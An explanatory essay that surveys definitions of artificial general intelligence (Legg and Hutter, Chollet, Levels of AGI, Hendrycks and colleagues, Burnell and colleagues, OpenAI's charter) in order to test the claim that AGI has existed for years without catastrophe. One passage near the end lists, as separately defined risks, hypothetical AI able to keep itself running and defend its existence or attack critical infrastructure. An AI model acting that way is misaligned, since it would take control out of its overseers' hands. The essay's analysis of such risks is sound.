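# Defining AGI so that "it has existed for years without catastrophe" can be checked

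## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, in contrast to a system that does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Authors differ on how broad and how able it must be, so people who look at the same systems disagree about whether AGI exists. Some researchers have warned for decades that AGI, or whatever comes soon after it, could kill a large part of humanity or take control of the world out of human hands. Other people now hold that AGI is already here, and a few put its arrival as far back as 2020. If they have the date right, it seems that one can say:

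> An AGI has existed for at least N years and no catastrophe has occurred.

In the claim "AGI has existed for N years without catastrophe", the speaker supplies the number N. To check the claim, one must know what counts as AGI, when it began to exist and what counts as a catastrophe, and people dispute all three. The claim that a bridge has carried traffic for ten years without collapsing has the same form, but an inspector can check it because he knows which bridge it is, when it opened and what a collapse looks like.

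### The argument behind the claim

People seldom care about the claim for its own sake. They care because it seems to refute the warnings, and the refutation, written out in full, needs four premises:

1. System S met capability standard D at time t. (A capability standard is the set of tasks, the level and the pass mark that a system must reach to count as AGI.)
2. S or its successors have since existed for N years, with real opportunity to do harm.
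3. No event above threshold C occurred in those years. (C is the size and kind of harm at which an event becomes a catastrophe.)
4. If AGI were as dangerous as the warnings had it, such an event would probably have occurred by now.

Therefore the warnings were wrong, or at least overstated.

Premises 1 to 3 restate the claim and add the condition that the system had a "real opportunity to do harm". The argument needs this condition because nobody would learn anything from the spotless record of a system that spent six years on a disconnected computer. Premise 4 concerns what the people who gave the warnings were committed to, namely how soon they expected trouble and from what sort of system. Because the claim doesn't include this premise, someone can accept the claim and still reject the conclusion. Someone can also deny that any AGI exists and think the warnings overblown for other reasons.

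"AGI" also has to mean the same thing throughout. If the system that met standard D in 2020 or 2022 is much weaker than the systems people warned about, the absence of catastrophe since then doesn't test those warnings.

### Who holds it

It is hard to find anyone who argues all four premises outright. Some people say that AGI has arrived, others say that the catastrophe is not coming, and the claim combines the two views.

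*AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, by the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), comes closest to making the whole argument. Sloan takes the word "general" literally. Earlier landmark systems each did the one thing they were trained to do, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, beat specialised models across a wide range of language tasks. For Sloan, AGI arrived with the paper that reported this result, which would make N a little over six. He suspects that people in the industry hesitate to declare success because "it feels like more should have changed". But he does not discuss warnings of catastrophe, and the expectation he most wants to dispel is that utopia is imminent.

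Others give later dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, and a forum post, *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)*, gives its date in the title. The investor Marc Andreessen says AGI arrived in early 2026, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). He dismisses the fear that AI will replace human jobs, rather than the fear of catastrophe. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also claimed that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

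The other half of the claim, "without catastrophe", also has advocates. In *The death of humanity*, Stephen Messer (2026) writes that humanity's death "is not coming" and that everyone who predicts it has something to sell. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects talk of extinction by 2030, though he grants that AI already causes harm and carries real risks. According to Neuroscience News, Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy, argues that AI poses no existential threat because it always works toward a goal people have set and does not currently act autonomously.

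These sceptics' reasons make it hard to combine the two halves of the claim. Mueller is not worried because present systems lack autonomy. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, lists faults in language models that he thinks nobody has solved in principle, including poor estimates of how likely their own beliefs are to be true. He also complains that enthusiasts now lower the bar for AGI to the reasoning of an ordinary drunk man. Somebody who expects no catastrophe because today's systems fall short of AGI cannot then count the years without one as years of AGI. Anyone making the full argument has to take the arrival date from the enthusiasts and find a separate reason for thinking that a real AGI would have shown its danger by now.

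### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security that warned about arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a title for a book of essays. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007, and the term spread from there.

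Legg and Goertzel wanted a name for a goal that AI research had neglected. In the 1990s AI was at a low point, and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports Goertzel's recollection that people took anyone who talked about building thinking machines for "a nutcase". The successes of the time were narrow, like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to get the field back to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI then, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's research look frivolous, although work on games later helped the whole field.

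The meaning of AGI then narrowed, which affects whether the claim is true. Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included a body. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposed test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry. According to Mitchell, people then dropped the physical world from the usual definitions, so that AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A language model can meet this last standard years before any machine meets the earlier ones that require physical skill. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still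 lack essential faculties.

### Replacing a question with a test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing faced a similar confusion over the question "Can machines think?" He thought it too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then has to say which is which. Turing guessed that by about the year 2000 a machine would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He offered those figures as a forecast, though many people have since treated them as a pass mark. Andreessen is referring to this game when he says that AI easily passed Turing's test with the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

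Turing's move is an example of an operational definition, which specifies the observations or procedure that decide whether a term applies to something. The name comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept such as length means no more than the operations by which we measure it. He drew the awkward consequence that if one person measures length with a rod and another with light signals, they are strictly speaking using two concepts, and only experience can show that the two agree.

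Procedures for deciding whether a system is AGI give different results. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The test used five families of definition and one position that the question has no yes-or-no answer. The claim could be confirmed only under a definition based on task performance alone. It failed under definitions that require a place in a classification of capabilities, a full profile on psychological tests, or efficient learning of new skills. It remained undecided under economic definitions because there was too little evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results may not hold for newer models. The disagreement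 between families is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

A definition of AGI can include numbers and still leave a lot open. A reader of the forum post *AGI is Here* proposed that an AGI must do better than 50 per cent of human participants on every task that testers are able to define. This supplies the tasks, the level and the pass mark, so testing could begin, but the result would still depend on who the participants are and which tasks the testers think of. Aguilera Briones calls such things hidden parameters and adds another, the conditions of access and effort, such as whether the people and the machine may look things up and how long each may try.

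Some psychologists would object to defining AGI at all. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. This is a serious objection to the term but a weaker one to the check, because we can determine whether a given system met a written standard on a given day even if the standard does not capture intelligence. Gopnik's view does cast doubt on whether meeting the standard has any bearing on danger.

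### Superintelligence and transformative AI

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans, or human organisations, at nearly all mental work. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Marcus, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Much of the fear about AI comes from that argument.

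Generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in Agüera y Arcas's view, already general. He also notes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. The argument in four premises depends heavily on which level is meant. If the standard is low, such as the conversation and exam results of an average adult, AGI comes early and N is large, but few people ever predicted that such a system would end the world. If the standard is near Good's, the warnings apply, but N shrinks toward zero.

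Some warnings also concern AI systems short of superintelligence. In the comments on *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, a reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a very demanding standard: an AI that beats a remote human worker at every task, on hardware costing ten dollars an hour. Christiano expects such a system to come only weeks before the "singularity", his word for runaway technological change, but he says most of the catastrophic risk comes before any system reaches that standard. If he is right, the test should include some systems well short of superintelligence, though it is hard to say which.

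The grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced a third term, "transformative AI", in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects and doesn't mention human-level ability, so a collection of narrow systems could satisfy it. Under Sloan's definition of AGI, the world can pass the threshold without noticing, "like crossing into another state without noticing the sign". That could not happen with transformative AI, because anyone who lived through six years of an industrial revolution would see substantial change.

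### Benchmark, human baseline, harness

Disputes about whether a system qualifies as AGI often involve benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a system can work out the goal of an unfamiliar interactive environment, and how to reach it, without written instructions.

The human baseline is the group of people whose performance the system is compared with. The post that dates AGI to 2022 reports that AI scored in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college admission exam. That is just above the middle of all students who take the exam, but it would be a poor result among students admitted to a selective university. Whether the same system passes can therefore depend on the baseline chosen. Mitchell also cautions that a person's exam score is usually a guide to what else they can do, but that this may not hold for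 a machine that has absorbed a great many exam questions.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. So "the system" in the claim has to mean a model together with its harness, because otherwise two people can test the same model and report different results.

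### AI in late 2026

The systems in question are changing quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which draws on the vendors' own announcements, lists new top models from three American companies within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between the 10th and the 18th. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders are tied at 62 points on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, unless Fable runs at its most expensive setting. He finds that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models in 2026 from these three companies and Meta. Anyone who dates AGI to 2020 is therefore including a long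 line of later models, most of which have been in use for only months.

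## Definitions by mental ability

Anyone who says that AGI has existed since 2020 needs a capability standard and a way to tell whether a system from that year met it. One approach defines general ability by what a mind can do, leaving out jobs, profits and effects on society. Researchers have proposed definitions ranging from a formula that covers every possible task to lists of human mental abilities with tests for each. They disagree about whether intelligence is what a system can already do or how fast it learns, and about how much one serious weakness should count.

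### Achieving goals in any environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns the phrase into a formula. (Shane Legg suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of learning.) An agent here is anything that takes actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads when tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or task fits this scheme, because the choice of rewards sets the goal.

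The formula is:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
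- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects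 Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The dispute matters because different weights could change how the agents rank.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it gets a lot of reward only in chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher, because it would learn simple regularities in almost every environment.

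Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which ones will stop. Somebody who has found a 500-bit program therefore can't, in general, rule out a 400-bit one. An approximation might still be good enough to rank systems, but we couldn't use it to decide whether any of them is AGI, because Υ has no pass mark and nobody knows where a human would score.

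### Learning rather than skill

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with unlimited practice data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail at the next new one. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors (what it knew or had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring new skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed.

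Suppose two programs both learn to win 90 per cent of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent if both started with the same priors. This matters for Sloan's case for 2020 because GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, so its wide range of language skills does not by itself show that it learned efficiently.

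To apply the definition, a tester needs tasks that are new to the system and rely only on priors that people also have. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose, and ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version. Aguilera Briones reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Such a score measures learning only if the puzzles are new to the system. Training a model on thousands of similar puzzles raises its skill, but the score does not show how much experience the model needed to reach that skill.

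People do sometimes use the word "intelligent" in Chollet's way. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that in schools, fast learners are called gifted more often than "walking encyclopedias" are. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is sympathetic to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A more practical problem is that Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, so his definition, like Legg and Hutter's, gives no date on which a system becomes AGI.

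### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out pass marks in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They classify systems on a grid. One side records generality, and separates narrow systems, which do one task or a few related ones, from general systems, which handle a wide range. The other side records performance in comparison with people. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the levels are:

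| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved |
| 1, Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

The human baseline here is "skilled adults", so a Competent translator has to match the median person who can translate. This is a higher standard than matching the median adult, who cannot translate. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, which lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI and has no entry for Virtuoso AGI.

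Applying the grid takes a lot of judgment. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends on which tasks are listed and how finely they are divided. Readers of the paper even disagree about where it places the language models of its time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and Aguilera Briones put them at Emerging AGI, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the paper rated them "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level.

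The names of the levels can also mislead. DeepMind researchers classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, the lowest level, in 2023, so someone could correctly report that they called it a form of AGI and count the years from its release. Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues consider level 2, Competent AGI, the match for most older ideas of AGI, and that they judged no public system had reached it. Under this definition, the number of years depends on whether the speaker means level 1 or level 2, so a claim that says only "AGI" is incomplete.

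### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the open-ended list of tasks with a fixed set of abilities. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and level of mental ability of "a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include people who warn of catastrophe, such as Yoshua Bengio, and the sceptic Gary Marcus.

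Hendrycks and colleagues take their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the model over about a century by giving many different tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from sixteen broad abilities, dropped six that concern the body and the senses, such as smell and touch, and formed ten machine abilities from the rest.

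Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models and an example task for each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
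| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
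| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

By this standard, GPT-4 was just over a quarter of the way to AGI in 2023, so anyone who dates AGI to 2020, 2022 or 2023 must be using a different one. The scores don't measure the models of late 2026, because the website for *A Definition of AGI* gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old.

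Anyone can score a newer model, because the definition specifies tasks and leaves testers free to use the best available questions. Hendrycks and colleagues see this freedom as protection against developers who train a model on a known test, and they advise testers to reword questions for the same reason. But people grade the answers by hand, so two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. That is workable for totals of 27 and 57, which are far below the 100 required for AGI. It would be much less satisfactory if one grader gave a system 96 and another gave it 100, because they would disagree about whether the system was an AGI.

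The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, and the authors say this is not a typical college graduate. Many graduates would presumably fall short on calculus or keeping a musical beat.

### How to combine the scores

Adding ten equal shares amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities, and the choice of mean matters a great deal when a system is uneven. Take a system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage:

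- The arithmetic mean is (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90 per cent.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0.
- The minimum, which counts only the worst ability, is also 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a kind of "amnesia" would severely limit such a system despite its score of 90 per cent, and they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total.

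If the pass mark is 100 per cent, the three rules agree, since a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 on everything. They can disagree when somebody sets a lower mark, say 90, or says that a model is "more than halfway to AGI". People will be tempted to set lower marks because so few humans would reach 100.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets brilliance in one ability pay for total failure in another. He proposes a family of means with an adjustable strictness, p. One raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then takes the p-th root. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = 0 stands for the geometric mean (as the limit), p = −1 gives the still harsher harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the minimum. Since he sees no single right value, Fourati averages the result over all values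 of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then drops from 58 per cent to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (He works from a total of 58 for GPT-5, a point above the published figure.)

He supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, and that GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because it covers two models on two different tests, and percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. His argument about people is better. Human abilities depend on one another, so poor working memory, for instance, limits reasoning, and a person with one ability at zero would be severely impaired.

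Fourati's method also has a hidden parameter. He replaces a score of zero with a small floor, one millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole product zero. With that floor, the system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets a geometric mean of about 25 per cent and about 38 per cent on his combined measure. With a floor of one thousandth, the same system's geometric mean would be about 50 per cent.

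How the abilities are divided has a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of sixteen abilities that counts long-term storage and retrieval as one, and they split it in two. If they had kept it as one ability and weighted storage and retrieval equally within it, the amnesiac system would score 100 on eight abilities and 50 on one. Its geometric mean would be about 93 per cent instead of 0. Averaging within an ability can also hide a failure. GPT-5's score of 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the card-sorting kind of task. Fourati calculates that the 70 would fall to 19 under a weighted geometric mean.

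Another option is to avoid averaging scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and admits a system to a level only if its worst result in every family passes a threshold. This rule is easy to state and check, and no strength can make up for a weakness. But because only the worst result in each family counts, one badly designed test could keep a system out. The paper also reserves the term AGI for systems that keep improving themselves without help, which is far more than Hendrycks and colleagues require.

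### Profiles against a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also avoid a total score. The group, all current or former Google DeepMind researchers, includes Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of *Levels of AGI*. They criticize earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people.

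Their taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. Their list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want testers to measure it separately.

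The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty that has to account for the fact that an AI system can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

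Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The paper does not specify which of these profiles would be AGI, so anyone claiming that a system is AGI has to choose a threshold. Being above the median in all ten is a higher standard than the ability of an average person, since fewer than half of all people would meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. The true share must be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

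The framework's published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), along with a contest offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Because the framework lacked good tests for half its faculties in March 2026, no one could use it then to determine whether a model was AGI. It is also hard to apply to the past, because a tester would need working copies of the systems of 2020 or 2022.

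### An amnesiac and a slow learner

Two imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ. One is excellent at everything except forming new long-term memories. The other knows everything that people know but learns slowly.

| Definition | Forms no new long-term memories | Knows everything, learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Loses some points; no pass mark | Loses many points; no pass mark |
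| Chollet | High in a single session, low over many | Low |
| *Levels of AGI* | Depends on the list of tasks | High, unless learning new skills is on the list |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90 per cent, so not AGI | 85 per cent or more, but not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Weak in learning or memory | Weak in learning |

Legg and Hutter show how a poor memory lowers an agent's score. In one of their environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. Only an agent that can take its last action into account learns this. The amnesiac system would learn it, since it remembers things for the length of a session, and would lose points only in environments that reward remembering over a long time.

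The slow learner does worse by Legg and Hutter's formula. It knows our world, but E contains every computable environment, and in most of them the system would have to work out the rules from scratch. The total reward in an environment can never exceed 1, so no environment can keep giving reward at the same rate forever, and a system that learns late has often missed much of the reward. Legg and Hutter intended this. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, whereas intelligence is the ability to adapt quickly.

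Chollet's definition is harder to apply to the amnesiac system. Within a session, the system may learn a new game from three examples, which is very efficient. But if it has to start again every morning, it keeps accumulating experience without gaining lasting skill. Whether it meets the definition depends on the period over which one measures, which his short definition does not specify.

His verdict on the slow learner is clear, but some will find it perverse because the system could outperform every human expert at their own work. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats what a system has already learned as a stock and its learning as a flow, and measures efficiency as the useful structure gained per unit of energy used. A model that no longer learns has an efficiency of zero, but its intelligence is not zero because it keeps its stock. The immediate danger from a system depends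 mainly on its stock, while the flow matters more for how it would cope when people change their defences.

Under *Levels of AGI*, whether the slow learner and the amnesiac qualify depends on which tasks the judge puts on the list. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* argues that AGI should also cover metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. If a judge required those, the slow learner could fail, and perhaps the amnesiac too, while a judge who simply counts tasks would pass both. The slow learner scores surprisingly high under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because most of the points go to things it can already do. Even if it scored nothing for induction, adaptation and memory storage, it would lose only 15 points.

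Burnell and colleagues class failing to take in new information as a failure of learning, and forgetting what was successfully learned as a failure of memory. The amnesiac system should fall below the human median on one or the other. But their memory faculty also includes knowledge of facts, at which the system excels. If testers average the whole faculty, the system could still score above the median. Merging storage and retrieval causes the same problem.

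The amnesiac resembles real systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storage, and developers compensate by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, since they are costly and fail on work that takes weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so notes and files that work as a memory should then count as one. The choice between these views can move the date of AGI by years, because a developer may add a notebook to a model long before anyone builds a model that learns from its own experience. It also affects how much years without catastrophe can show. A system that forgets everything at the end of each session would have difficulty carrying out a plan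 lasting months, so a record without catastrophe from such systems is weak evidence about systems that remember.

### Do human categories fit machines?

The broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model are patterns in how people differ. Psychologists group two tests under the same ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Machines don't necessarily show the same pattern. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent in mathematics and zero for remembering what a user told it earlier in the day, a combination that would be very strange in a person. This is one reason Mitchell is cautious about reading a machine's exam score as one would a person's.

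*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has gone on largely without reference to psychologists' work on human tests. Psychologists define general intelligence as the common factor behind scores on many different tests, and researchers can test many AI systems to investigate whether they have such a factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many AI abilities improve together as the amount of computation used in training increases. This suggests some sort of common factor, but it doesn't show that AI abilities divide into the same ten groups as human abilities.

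Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start from them. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will probably have processes that people lack. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They answer that the taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. They do not require a machine to have anything like human long-term memory, as long as it can keep track of information over time.

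This reply works well enough for the question of whether a machine can do everything a human mind can do, because the categories then only have to form a complete checklist and need not describe how the machine works. It works less well for predicting from a good profile that a machine will perform well on untested tasks. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

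A checklist of human abilities may also miss the abilities that matter most for catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI separately from AGI, and say that these could arrive before or after it. They include AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, AI that can keep itself running and defend its existence, and AI that can do all AI research without people. A system could fail the memory tests and still have one of these abilities, or pass all ten sets of tests and have none of them.

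## Definitions by work and economic effect

Economic definitions are based on work itself, so they do not depend on the uncertain link between mental tests and job performance. Some concern the tasks or jobs a system could do if people used it. Others require a visible change in the economy, so whether a system qualifies also depends on how people use it.

### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, chief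 executive Sam Altman restated the company's mission without defining AGI.

"Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree, and the charter does not specify how much human supervision it allows. If an AI drafts contracts and a lawyer reads each one before it goes out, the AI does most of the labour but does not work alone. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of narrow programs could also qualify, as with transformative AI.

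"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming an ordinary adult, the median person in the trade or the best one. It is also unclear whether the humans may use AI. An accountant with a good AI assistant is harder to outperform than the same accountant was in 2018, so a baseline that allows AI use would rise as models improve.

The "most" in "most economically valuable work" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. In an economy of six clerks who earn $30,000 a year each and four engineers who earn $100,000 each, an AI that can do everything the clerks do, and nothing the engineers do, covers 60 per cent of the jobs but only 31 per cent of the wages ($180,000 out of $580,000). Once the AI does clerical work for almost nothing, the price of that work falls and the engineers' share of the economy's value approaches 100 per cent. At the new prices, the AI would do almost none of the "economically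 valuable work", although its abilities had not changed. A tester can avoid this only by using the prices of a fixed year.

"Economically valuable work" includes bricklaying and nursing unless the definition excludes them, and a language model without a body can do neither. The phrase could also cover unpaid work such as raising children, which earns no wage.

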